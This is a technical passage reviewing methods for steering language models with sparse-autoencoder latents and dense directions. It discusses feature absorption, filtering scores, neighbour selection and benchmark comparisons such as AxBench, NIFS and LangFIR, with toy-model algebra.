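In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov give each latent one score for what activates it and another for what it does to the output. Both scores rely on the logit lens, which multiplies a decoder direction by the model's output token vectors. The result ranks the tokens that the direction would promote if it reached the output unchanged. Let $L$ be the top 20 tokens for a latent, and let $T$ be the tokens that activate it most strongly in a sample of 20 to 100 sentences. The input score is the share of $T$ that also appears in $L$:

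$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," once with the latent strongly amplified and once without. Each run gets the value

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token from $L$, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score $S_{out}$ is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without. For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracket is almost 1, so the score is roughly the probability that steering gives to the latent's best token.

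Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in total. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. A layer 8 latent that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, and strong steering with it only made the model repeat "school". A layer 22 latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. Few latents scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words that commonly occur next to the expected one. For example, steering with a latent for "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

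Dropping latents with low output scores raised the average number of target tokens in a generated text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while dropping latents at random had no such effect. Part of this gain comes from avoiding early layers, because latents from later layers alone averaged about 0.8. The target-token count and the output score also use the same token list, $L$, so some agreement between them is expected.

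AxBench, a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is a more independent test because a language model judges whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Arad and colleagues used its 1,000 pairs of a concept and a latent from two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

| Layer | SAE score reported by Wu and colleagues | New run without a filter | New run with $S_{out} \geq 0.1$ |
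|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

The paper's main reported gain of two to three times comes from comparing the last column with the first. Compared with the unfiltered run in the same set-up, the gain is 1.9 times at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. The filter discards pairs without looking for a better latent for the same concept, so the filtered average covers only concepts whose latent happens to steer well. The result shows that the output score can be useful for identifying latents that won't work, but a user whose "animal" latent is discarded still needs another latent for that concept.

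### Would the filter keep the parent latent?

The output score probably favours an absorbing latent over the parent latent, because it depends on the probability of a single token. Suppose strong steering with either latent makes the next word almost certainly an animal. An ideal "animal" latent spreads this probability over all animal words, so if there are 50 equally likely words, each gets about 0.02. A "dog" latent that has absorbed "animal" might give "dog" a probability of 0.8. A threshold of 0.1 would then remove the parent latent and keep the absorbing one. The parent latent would pass only if it mainly promoted the word "animal" itself rather than the names of all animals.

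This bias would exist without absorption, since any narrow latent concentrates probability on fewer words. Absorption makes the mistake harder to notice, because the "dog" latent also contains the "animal" direction. The input score doesn't help either, because it uses only the tokens that activate a latent most strongly. An "animal" latent that doesn't activate on dogs can still have a perfect score.

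A better score for a general concept would replace $L$ with a list of the concept's children. It would use both the smallest change that steering makes to any child's logit and the spread of the changes across children. In the earlier example of a split latent, adding $2(p + c)$ raised the logit of "cat" by 2 and that of "dog" by 4, whereas adding $2p$ would raise both by 2. The smallest change is the same for both latents, so the spread is needed to tell which one is the parent.

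### Adding neighbouring latents

If the concept has split, no single latent will have a small spread, so the practical remedy is to combine several. Many methods rank latents by how differently they behave on positive and negative examples, take the top $k$, and add up their decoder directions, weighted by their average activations. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou show that the top $k$ is often not the best choice. They kept the 50 highest-ranked latents in Gemma 2 2B, added 50 drawn at random from the next 100, and repeated the draw 32 times. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100.

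Liu and colleagues also compared the latents with a probe's direction. Similarity to the probe fell quickly with rank, but a few low-ranked latents were still close to it, which they attribute to feature splitting. Their method, NIFS, is meant to recover such latents without using the probe. It goes down the ranking and adds each latent along with its nearest neighbours from the top $2k$, measured by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, until it has $k$ latents. Each neighbour's weight is its average activation multiplied by its highest similarity to any core latent.

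Liu and colleagues tested NIFS with four ranking methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. The three tasks were to make the output positive in sentiment, to make it non-toxic, and to make the model use the intended source when its memory and the prompt disagree. NIFS raised all 24 success rates, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points and by 1.4 on average. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, it raised 11 of 12, by at most 2.75 points. Replacing the neighbours with random latents from the same pool lowered success on the non-toxicity task by 2 to 6 points, so the choice of neighbours matters. The evidence for weighting them by similarity is less clear, because the table that tests it is labelled Gemma 2 2B but largely repeats results given elsewhere for Llama 2 7B.

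In the toy model, combining split latents can work because averaging latents that write $p + c_1$ to $p + c_n$ keeps $p$ at full strength and shrinks the differences between children, as a difference in means does with balanced examples. This requires roughly equal weights, but weights based on average activation favour the children most common in the examples.

Cosine similarity is also an uncertain guide to shared meaning, because unrelated latents can be more similar than related ones. In Liu and colleagues' examples for the non-toxicity task, a latent for anger has neighbours for profanity and strong negative emotion, with similarities of about 0.2. A latent for medical test results has a neighbour for punctuation at 0.44, and one for differing views in relationships has a neighbour for programming errors, also at 0.44.

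A neighbour search would probably miss many absorbing latents, because their decoder directions can be almost unrelated to the parent's. Leaving them out helps when promoting the general concept, since adding them would mostly add specific concepts, but it makes removal incomplete because they still carry the general concept.

### Testing several strengths and contexts

A latent that passes these tests at one strength may behave differently at another. The toy model shows how this can happen with an absorbing latent. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.2, "cat" 0.1 and all non-animal words together 0.7, with the same effects on logits as above. Adding $\alpha(p + c)$ changes these probabilities as follows:

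| $\alpha$ | dog | cat | non-animal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

At low strength, "cat" becomes slightly more likely and the latent might pass for "animal". At high strength, "dog" crowds out every other animal.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, propose routinely testing a range of steering strengths. Their grid has a column for each strength and three rows: a single latent, a group of latents steered together, and random directions that distort the activations equally. The grid tests whether a label taken from a latent's top-activating texts also describes what the latent does to the output. They list absorption and splitting among the reasons such labels can be incomplete.

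One latent in Gemma 2 2B (instruction-tuned) fires on statements in which the model denies being human. Without steering, 97 per cent of 36 answers to open-ended personal questions contained such a disclaimer. Subtracting 200 units of the latent's decoder direction reduced this to 61 per cent, but the share of answers using a collective "we" rose from 6 to 100 per cent. The text stayed as varied as normal, so the latent controls something that its label does not mention.

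The equivalent result in Qwen3 1.7B is less convincing. Disclaimers fell from 88 to 34 per cent as a contemplative style replaced them, but only 12 of 96 answers passed a check for repetition. A preregistered screen of 50 Qwen latents found no further coherent case, though Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths that changed its style. It is therefore unknown how often labels mislead in this way. In the same screen, common quality checks for loops and very short answers missed damage in some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

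A single latent can seem unimportant because others make up for its absence. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen latents related to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three put meaningless codes in place of ingredients or parts in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with none of 360 for five other groups of three and 6 of 2,400 for random directions.

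But suppressing a group also makes a larger change than suppressing one latent at the same strength. The three unit-length directions add up to a vector 1.91 units long, so suppressing the group at 500 is similar in size to suppressing one latent at 955. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing one latent at the matching strength damaged 12.5 per cent of unrelated outputs, compared with 20.8 per cent for the group. With only 24 outputs each, that difference could be due to chance. Comparisons between a group and a single latent should therefore use vectors of equal length.

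Effects can also vary between contexts at a fixed strength. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this variation by zeroing a latent in up to 64 contexts and recording the change in all the model's logits each time. With $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$ as these changes, their main measure of consistency is the average cosine similarity between pairs:

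$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

If $C$ is near 1, removing the latent always shifts the output in the same direction. If $C$ is low, further tests check whether the shifts point in opposite directions along one axis, form a few clusters, or fill a low-dimensional space.

They applied this to three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. Very few latents had a single stable direction. Among those selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in, and active in enough contexts to judge, 5 of 7,715 had one in the ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in the TopK SAE, and 6 of 1,750 in the Matryoshka SAE, a design that trains nested dictionaries of different sizes. Between 14 and 36 per cent had a looser low-dimensional pattern. Three of the 239 latents associated with operations such as copying a word from the prompt had a stable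 direction, which is unsurprising because the word to copy keeps changing.

These results weaken the assumption that a latent always changes the output in the same way, but they don't show that general concepts are almost impossible to steer. $C$ covers the whole vocabulary, so changes in unrelated words can hide a consistent effect on the concept. For example, if every change combines the same shift of length 1 towards animal words with an unrelated shift of length 2 that differs each time, $C$ is only 0.2. Restricting the comparison to the concept's children would test whether the latent affects them consistently, which is what matters for steering.

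The method can also miss absorption because it uses only contexts in which the latent is active. An "animal" latent that doesn't activate on dogs could therefore appear perfectly consistent. Adding the latent's direction in contexts where it is inactive would test these cases too.

### Choosing a vector by its measured effect

Measured effects can also be used to construct a steering vector. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, add a vector to the model, let it write, and run the resulting text through the unsteered model and an SAE. The effect of the vector is the change in each latent's average activation:

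$$y = \mathbb{E}_{steered}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{unsteered}[f]$$

The effect of steering with a latent often differs from what its label suggests. For example, a latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but adding its decoder direction makes the model write the digits of years.

Chalnev and colleagues measured $y$ for 50,000 vectors, each scaled to increase the model's prediction loss by the same amount, and fitted a linear formula $\hat y = xM + b$ to predict the effect of any vector $x$. Column $M_j$ is the direction that most increases latent $j$ in the generated text. The constant $b$ captures latents that become more active almost whatever the vector is, and $Mb$ is the direction that raises them. The targeted vector promotes the chosen latent and counteracts these side effects:

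$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

A test on nine topics, including London, weddings and anger, compared targeted vectors with simpler ones. A language model rated how well each text matched the topic and how coherent it was, and the two ratings were multiplied to give a final score. With each method at its best strength, targeted vectors averaged 0.36, a difference in means 0.22, and the decoder directions of relevant latents 0.13. For London, targeted vectors scored 0.54 and decoder directions 0.006.

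If the target is an absorbed latent, this method could steer away from the child concept, because it measures effects with the latent's encoder and a fully absorbed "animal" latent doesn't fire on dogs. Suppose that adding $p$ produces text with four cats and one dog, while adding $p - c$ produces five cats. The latent fires four times on the first text and five times on the second, so the fitted direction would lean towards $p - c$. In the toy model, absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder direction intact, but a vector fitted to the latent's activations would lean away from the cases where the latent fails to fire.

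The algebra suggests a repair, though it is not a published result. Instead of the single column $M_j$, use a weighted sum over the parent latent and its absorbing latents:

$$\sum_j (d_j \cdot \hat p)\, M_j$$

Here $\hat p$ is the parent's direction scaled to unit length. In the toy model, this sum predicts how much of the parent concept the generated text contains, whether the text is about cats or dogs. The repair requires a list of the absorbing latents, which can't be identified from the measured effects alone. Chalnev and colleagues acknowledge that their basic method has a related limit, since it can only target concepts that have their own latent. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* builds on their approach by selecting several latents and optimising one vector for the whole set.

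### Filtering a dense direction through an SAE

A user with labelled examples can use the SAE to clean a dense direction. Zhao, Wu and colleagues do this in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They encode every example, scale up the latents that best separate positive from negative examples, and decode the result. They then compute the steering vector from these altered activations, using either a difference in means or a probe. They report steering success rates 4 to 16 per cent higher than with unfiltered vectors.

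Because the decoder is linear, the filtered difference in means is a weighted sum of decoder directions:

$$r' = \sum_i s_i \left(\bar f_i^{\,P} - \bar f_i^{\,N}\right) d_i$$

$\bar f_i^{\,P}$ and $\bar f_i^{\,N}$ are the latent's average activations on the positive and negative examples, and $s_i$ is the factor by which the filter scales the latent, or zero if the filter drops it. Under full absorption, if four fifths of the positive examples contain only the parent and one fifth also contain the child, the parent latent averages 0.8 and the child latent 0.2. Keeping both latents gives $0.8p + 0.2(p + c) = p + 0.2c$, while keeping only the parent latent gives $0.8p$, which removes the child component.

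The filter can also increase the bias towards a common example of the concept. If 90 per cent of the animal examples are about dogs, the "dog" latent averages 0.9 and the "animal" latent 0.1. A filter that keeps only the latent with the largest difference gives $0.9(p + c)$, which favours dogs even more than the unfiltered $p + 0.9c$. Balanced examples therefore matter at least as much with filtering as without it.

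Zhao and colleagues encode ordinary activations with the SAE first and subtract afterwards, which avoids two problems with passing a steering vector through the SAE. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* explains why that approach is misleading. A steering vector lies outside the range of activations on which the SAE was trained, and it can contain negative amounts of a feature, which an SAE cannot represent because its activations are never negative.

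### Removing a concept with a group of latents

For removal, the obvious response to absorption is to zero the absorbing latents along with the parent latent. The toy model shows why this removes too much. On an input that contains both concepts, with absorption of degree $\delta$, zeroing both latents gives

$$a' = p + c - (1 - \delta)\,p - (c + \delta p) = 0$$

For any value of $\delta$, the edit removes both the parent and the child. In a spelling task, an edit meant to remove only the information that "short" starts with S would also remove the word "short".

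The repair is to zero the parent latent and subtract only the parent's component of each absorbing latent. With $A$ as the set of absorbing latents, the edit is

$$a' = a - f_p\, d_p - \sum_{j \in A} f_j\,(d_j \cdot \hat p)\,\hat p$$

In the toy model, $d_c \cdot \hat p = \delta$, so the joint input becomes

$$a' = p + c - (1 - \delta)\,p - \delta p = c$$

Under full absorption ($\delta = 1$), the three edits compare as follows:

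| Edit | Parent alone, $p$ | Joint input, $p + c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the parent latent | $0$ | $p + c$ |
| Zero the parent and child latents | $0$ | $0$ |
| Zero the parent latent, subtract the parent component of the child latent | $0$ | $c$ |

Fixing the length of the decoder directions does not change these results.

In a language model, the difference between the edits can be much larger. If the "short" latent fires at 50, zeroing it removes a vector of length 50. Because its similarity with the "starts with S" probe is 0.12, the repair removes a vector of length 6 and leaves nearly all of the latent's contribution in place. A control experiment by Chanin and colleagues gives some reason to expect this to work, because that small component accounted for almost all of the latent's effect on spelling.

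The same calculation corrects clamping. The parent's total strength is $f_p + \sum_{j \in A} f_j\,(d_j \cdot \hat p)$. If this total replaces $f_p$ in the clamping formula, clamping to a target of 3 turns $p + c$ into $3p + c$, as intended.

The repair depends on the list $A$ and the direction $\hat p$. If the list omits the "shark" latent, "animal" stays in texts about sharks. If it includes a latent that has absorbed nothing but overlaps with $\hat p$ by chance, the edit subtracts too much. The parent latent's decoder direction can serve as $\hat p$ in the toy model, but feature hedging may skew it in a real SAE. A probe or a difference in means from balanced examples may then be better. Projecting $\hat p$ out of the whole activation gives the same result in the toy model and needs no list. The group edit is worth the extra work only when other concepts that should stay also lie partly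 along $\hat p$.

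## How to decide between a latent and a dense direction

Two broad comparisons found that dense directions usually steer better than SAE latents. Absorption may not explain this gap, because both comparisons steered by adding a latent's decoder direction, which absorption leaves intact in the toy model. It helps to consider the source of a vector, which can be an SAE or a set of labelled examples, separately from how it is used. A user can add a decoder direction or project it out exactly like a dense direction. Only zeroing, clamping and conditional steering depend on the latent's activation.

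### Scores on hundreds of concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods at layers 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B version. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to match it. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that expressed it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses as negative examples. The dense methods learned from these 144 examples. The basic SAE method used the latent that the label came from, and a variant used whichever latent best separated the same examples.

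They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept gets a higher score than a random passage without it. The test passages included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For steering, the model answered ten instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. They used five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to score it.

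| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

These are averages over the four places. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1, a single vector, to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write the positive responses.

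Using the examples to choose latents closes 90 per cent of the gap in detection between SAEs and the difference in means. Absorption and other encoder faults can explain only the remaining 0.025, although testing on whole passages can hide a latent's failure to activate on single tokens, since a text about a dog usually mentions other things that activate an "animal" latent. The latents that detected better did not steer better, and the probe detects almost perfectly but steers worse than the latents.

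The difference in means beat the labelled latent on average, but its lead varied across concepts and layers. It won on 58.7 per cent of concepts, counting ties as half, according to the results table (the text gives 61.6 per cent). Its lead was about 0.12 at the earlier layer of the 2B model and 0.13 at the earlier layer of the 9B model, but only 0.03 and 0.02 at the later layers.

The scores are weak evidence about general concepts. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss higher-level abstractions, and they partly blame this for the SAEs' poor results. The judge also checked only whether a concept appeared in the answer, so an "animal" vector that made the model write about dogs every time could get full marks.

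### Directions from activations and from gradients

A dense direction can come from several kinds of signal. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) varied the signal while holding the data fixed. They used ten models, with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, and 15 tasks covering meaning, facts, grammar, language and simple algorithms. They defined each concept by pairs of words that could continue the same text, such as "she" and "he".

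For each pair, let $F_i$ be the signal for the word that really occurred and $A_i$ the signal for the alternative. The simplest estimate is the average difference

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i o_i\,(F_i - A_i)$$

where $o_i$ is 1 or −1 and makes all the differences point towards the same side of the concept. The other estimator, called IEND, trains a one-unit encoder and decoder to predict the differences from the signals. Three signals and two estimators give six methods:

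| Signal | Average difference | Trained encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | CAA | ActIEND |
| Gradient with respect to activations | CAGA | AGIEND |
| Gradient with respect to the model's parameters | CGA | GRADIEND |

CAA stands for Contrastive Activation Addition, described in the opening section. The methods in the last row change the model's weights, whereas the other four add a vector to its activations. For reference, Drechsel and Herbold also tested published SAEs. In each layer, they picked the latent with the highest average activation on the target class after subtracting its averages on the other classes and on neutral text. They then chose the layer by how well it detected the concept, and steered by adding the latent's decoder direction at every token before the target.

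The intervention score is the average of how much strengthening the concept raises the target word's probability and how much weakening the concept lowers it. The strengths were chosen on separate validation data, excluding any that damaged the model's general predictions by more than a small amount. For example, an average loss of 3 could rise to at most about 3.04.

CAA was the best detector overall, and CGA had the strongest interventions. CAGA's interventions were about twice as effective as CAA's, so most of the benefit of gradients is available without editing the weights. The SAE latents had the lowest mean intervention score, 0.050, which is an average change of five percentage points in the target word's probability. The trained encoder and decoder usually made detection worse, and they consistently improved interventions only when the signal was activations.

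Gradients have a built-in advantage on this measure. Among small vectors of the same length, the one with the largest average effect points along the average gradient. CAGA's gradients come from the same kind of next-word prediction that the test measures, at the position where the model makes that prediction. CAA's activations come from one position later, because the two members of a pair are identical until the target word appears. CAGA's advantage over CAA largely disappeared when both used all layers instead of a selected one. Drechsel and Herbold did not measure longer texts.

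They cite absorption and splitting as reasons to learn a direction for a concept specified in advance, but did not measure either. To weaken a concept, they subtracted its direction and never zeroed a latent. In the toy model, subtracting the direction works whether or not the latent is absorbed.

The SAE scores for individual tasks should also be read with some caution. For gender in GPT-2, the main results give an average of 0.078 for the SAE latents, slightly below CAA's 0.090, but a table of additional baselines gives 0.194 for what should be the same method, more than twice CAA's score.

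### Continents and languages

In the task closest to a general concept, the model must name the continent of a city. One prompt states that Toronto is in North America and then names Pilibhit, a city in India. Karvonen and colleagues expect pairs such as "India" and its parent "Asia" to produce absorption. No test city appears in the training data, so a direction has to work for new children of the concept. The table gives intervention scores for three models whose detailed results include every method. For the dense methods, it uses the versions that learn one continent at a time, as the SAE latents do.

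| Model | SAE latent | CAA | CAGA | CGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| GPT-2 | 0.130 | 0.034 | 0.100 | 0.082 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.114 | 0.286 | 0.208 | 0.390 |

In the two smaller models, the latents steered continents better than activation means did, and in GPT-2 they beat all three dense methods in the table. In Gemma 3 1B they came last, so the overall ranking is a poor guide to a single concept in a single model. These scores are also averages over cities, so the latent could still have no effect on some group of cities. The test counts only the name of the continent, so it doesn't show whether steering "Asia" raises the probability of Indian, Chinese and Thai subjects equally.

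Languages are general concepts too, because a text in Portuguese can be about anything. In one of Drechsel and Herbold's two language tasks, the model names the language that people speak in a city. The SAE latents scored 0.132 in GPT-2, compared with 0.110 for CAA and 0.092 for CGA. In Gemma 3 1B, they scored 0.048, compared with 0.063 for CAA and 0.004 for CGA.

In the other task, the model continues a sentence in English, French or German. Latents detected the language very well (0.952 in Gemma 3 1B), but almost no method could change the output, with scores of 0.021 or less in that model. This is probably because the measure tracks the probability of one particular word, such as "book", and steering more strongly towards English does not make "book" more likely than other English words.

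In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) measured the language of the output directly and got a very different result. Their prompt asked for a translation without naming the target language, which steering had to supply. To find latents for a language, they ran 100 sentences in that language and 100 sequences of random tokens through the SAE. They kept the latents that fired on nearly all the sentences and discarded those that also fired on nearly all the random sequences. This usually left fewer than five latents per language. The steering vector is the sum of their decoder directions, weighted by average activation.

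The score multiplies the share of outputs in the right language by BLEU, a measure of translation quality. It covers twelve languages and three datasets.

| Model | LangFIR | Difference in means | Difference in means of SAE activations | Prompt naming the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.5 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.6 | 23.9 | 23.2 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.4 | 22.2 | 4.7 | 34.7 |

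A few well-chosen latents matched or slightly beat the dense direction, even though the difference in means had the benefit of translated sentence pairs. The lead is so small that it is weak evidence for choosing latents. LangFIR has two extra settings, with nine combinations to choose from, and Wong and colleagues tuned all methods on 20 validation examples for each of four languages. In a second test, where the model read an English text and had to answer questions about it in another language, LangFIR averaged 19.4 and the difference in means 18.9, although the difference in means was ahead on Gemma 3 4B.

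The gap between LangFIR and the difference in means is much larger for single languages than on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, LangFIR scored 16.1 for Polish and 19.9 for Czech, while the difference in means scored 6.9 and 12.0. But LangFIR scored 2.7 for Dutch and 4.5 for Vietnamese, while the difference in means scored 23.7 and 19.7. Someone who needs one language should test both methods on it.

Wong and colleagues projected the decoder directions of the latents selected for each language out of the activations, one layer at a time. This made the model worse at predicting text in that language and left the other languages almost unaffected, except that removing the English directions had nearly no effect. They suggest that information about English is mixed with general concepts and spread over many latents. If so, a very common concept may have no latent worth steering, and a dense direction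 is the natural alternative. However, they did not compare the two methods for removing English.

### What a difference in means picks up

A dense direction has faults of its own. The difference in means includes everything that is more common in the positive examples than in the negative ones. If feature $g$ has strength 1 whenever it is present, and it occurs in a share $s_g^+$ of the positive examples and $s_g^-$ of the negative ones, then

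$$r = \sum_g (s_g^+ - s_g^-)\, g$$

In the toy experiment, the child is present in a fifth of the inputs that contain the parent. The unrelated features cancel, so the dense direction is $r = p + 0.2c$. Adding $2r$ to an input that contains only the parent produces $3p + 0.4c$, so steering towards "animal" also steers slightly towards "dog". Adding the absorbed parent latent's decoder direction instead gives $3p$, with no child component. The absorbed latent is therefore better than the dense direction for promoting the concept here.

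Projecting out $r$ distorts the result further. If a share $q$ of the positive examples contains the child, then $r = p + qc$, and projection leaves

$$\text{on } p:\ \ \frac{q}{1+q^2}\,(q\,p - c) \qquad\qquad \text{on } p + c:\ \ \frac{1-q}{1+q^2}\,(c - q\,p)$$

| Share of examples with the child | What remains of $p$ | What remains of $p + c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0$ | $c$ |
| 0.2 | $0.04p - 0.19c$ | $-0.15p + 0.77c$ |
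| 0.5 | $0.20p - 0.40c$ | $-0.20p + 0.40c$ |
| 0.9 | $0.45p - 0.50c$ | $-0.05p + 0.06c$ |

When dogs make up 0.2 of the animal examples used to learn the direction, projecting it out removes nearly all of "animal" from texts about dogs and texts about other animals, but also removes about a quarter of "dog". At a share of 0.9, it erases "dog" along with "animal" in texts about dogs, and leaves almost half of "animal" in texts about other animals. Zeroing an absorbed latent fails to remove "animal" from texts about dogs.

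A user who has labels for the child can repair this. In the toy model, the average activation for dogs minus the average for the other animals gives $c$. Removing the component of $r$ along $c$ then leaves $p$.

Hedging gives latents a very similar flaw. With the same frequencies, the single hedged latent described earlier had a decoder component of 0.24 along the child for each unit along the parent, compared with 0.2 for the difference in means. So if an SAE has no latent for a child, its general latent may be no cleaner than a dense direction.

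Properties unrelated to the hierarchy can enter the difference in means in the same way. In Wu and colleagues' data, GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones. Any consistent stylistic difference between the two models therefore has a weight of about 1, the same as the concept. The negative examples are also 70 per cent text, 15 per cent code and 15 per cent mathematics, while the positive examples for a text concept are all text. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical biases in the generated data.

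Gradient directions avoid some of this, because they respond only to what affects the target word. They still depend on which target words the user chooses. At the final layer, where the probability of token $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\ell \cdot g(y))$, the gradient of its log-probability is

$$\nabla_\ell \log P(y \mid \ell) = g(y) - \sum_{y'} P(y' \mid \ell)\, g(y')$$

The sum is the same for both members of a pair, so the difference between their gradients is the difference between two token vectors. If "dog" is the target in nine pairs out of ten, the average is biased towards "dog", as a difference in means would be.

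Dense directions are also unreliable from one model to another. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues address the unreliability of steering vectors in a 2025 paper, *Understanding (un)reliability of steering vectors in language models*. In the tests by Drechsel and Herbold, CAA scored 0.022 for gender in Gemma 2 2B and 0.376 in Mistral 7B, while ActIEND, which uses the same signal, scored 0.396 in Gemma and 0.024 in Mistral. A probe on Qwen 3.5 2B detected gender perfectly, but steering with it scored 0.009, compared with 0.234 for CAGA.

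Labels have become cheaper. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each generated example, so 144 examples cost less than one cent, and that many for each of 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. Covering a general concept's children evenly is harder. A language model asked for 72 texts about animals will probably write about dogs and cats far more often than about sharks. LangFIR's results barely changed when it used 10 sentences instead of 100, but every sentence in a language is an example of that language, whereas each animal needs its own examples.

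### Other explanations for the gap

A latent can steer worse than a dense direction for several reasons, and most have more direct evidence behind them than absorption does.

The choice of latents greatly affects steering. When Wong and colleagues left out the random-token filter and retuned the remaining settings, their score on Llama 3.1 8B fell by a factor of 19. The vector then consisted mostly of latents for punctuation, spacing and similar properties. Arad and colleagues also raised the SAE results on AxBench by selecting latents by output score, but only for concepts whose latents passed their filter. Using more latents without a better filter has less effect. Drechsel and Herbold tried groups of up to 128 latents, chosen for detection, and found only modest changes.

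Absorption could put an absorbing latent at the top of the ranking, as in the earlier example where most of the texts were about dogs. Choosing better texts could prevent this without changing the SAE.

The layer matters as well. Drechsel and Herbold chose it by detection performance, which worked poorly for steering with SAEs. Adding the latents' directions at all layers gave an intervention score 0.020 higher on average than using the selected layer, and the single layer scored higher in only 31 per cent of comparisons. For CAGA, the selected layer scored 0.072 higher on average than all layers. This way of choosing the layer therefore put latents at a disadvantage against CAGA.

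The token position of the examples also matters. A latent that fires on the word "Asia" may only detect that the word has appeared, whereas steering has to act before the model writes it. When Drechsel and Herbold selected latents at the token before the target, the mean SAE intervention score rose from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the scores of the gradient methods. The improvement was large in Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B but absent in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

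Steering strength is hard to compare fairly across methods. Wu and colleagues multiplied each steering factor by a maximum activation, which they took from Neuronpedia for SAEs and from their own evaluation data for the other methods. The same list of factors could therefore cover a suitable range for one method and miss it for another. They also used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B to steer the instruction-tuned version.

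Hedging may also contribute, but none of the three studies measured it. Some SAEs may lack a suitable latent. For positive and negative emotion, Drechsel and Herbold found no latent in some models that detected the concept, while the dense methods still detected it to some degree.

The two studies differ enough in task, selection and measure to account for their disagreement, and the SAEs do not explain it. For the two Gemma 3 models, Drechsel and Herbold used Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with 16,000 latents and a low L0, as did Wong and colleagues. In spelling tasks, a low L0 is associated with more absorption, so these SAEs may well have absorbed some general concepts. Yet similar SAEs produced some of the weakest interventions in one study and the best in the other.

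### A test that would isolate absorption

Absorption differs from the other explanations in that it affects only operations that depend on the latent's activation, and only on children that have their own absorbing latents. A test should therefore compare absorbed children with non-absorbed ones, and compare zeroing a latent with projecting out its decoder direction. Both operations use the same direction, layer and token positions, so a poor choice of any of these should harm both.

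To run the test, the experimenter would take one general latent and sort the concept's children by whether it fires on them, using a probe to confirm that the model represents the concept in every case. A prompt such as "A dog is a kind of" then gives a margin between "animal" and wrong answers. For each child, let $Z$ be the fall in this margin when the latent is zeroed, and $\Pi$ the fall when its decoder direction is projected out. The quantity of interest is

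$$T = \overline{(\Pi - Z)}_{\text{absorbed}} - \overline{(\Pi - Z)}_{\text{not absorbed}}$$

where the bars are averages over children. In the toy model, if one unit of $p$ adds one unit to the margin, both operations lower it by 1 on non-absorbed children. On fully absorbed children, projection still lowers it by 1 and zeroing does nothing, so $T = 1$. With partial absorption, $T = \delta$. The figures below are invented and show how the result would separate the explanations.

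| Explanation | Cat: zero | Cat: project | Dog: zero | Dog: project | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "dog" latent has absorbed "animal" | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Hedging has skewed the decoder direction | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0 |
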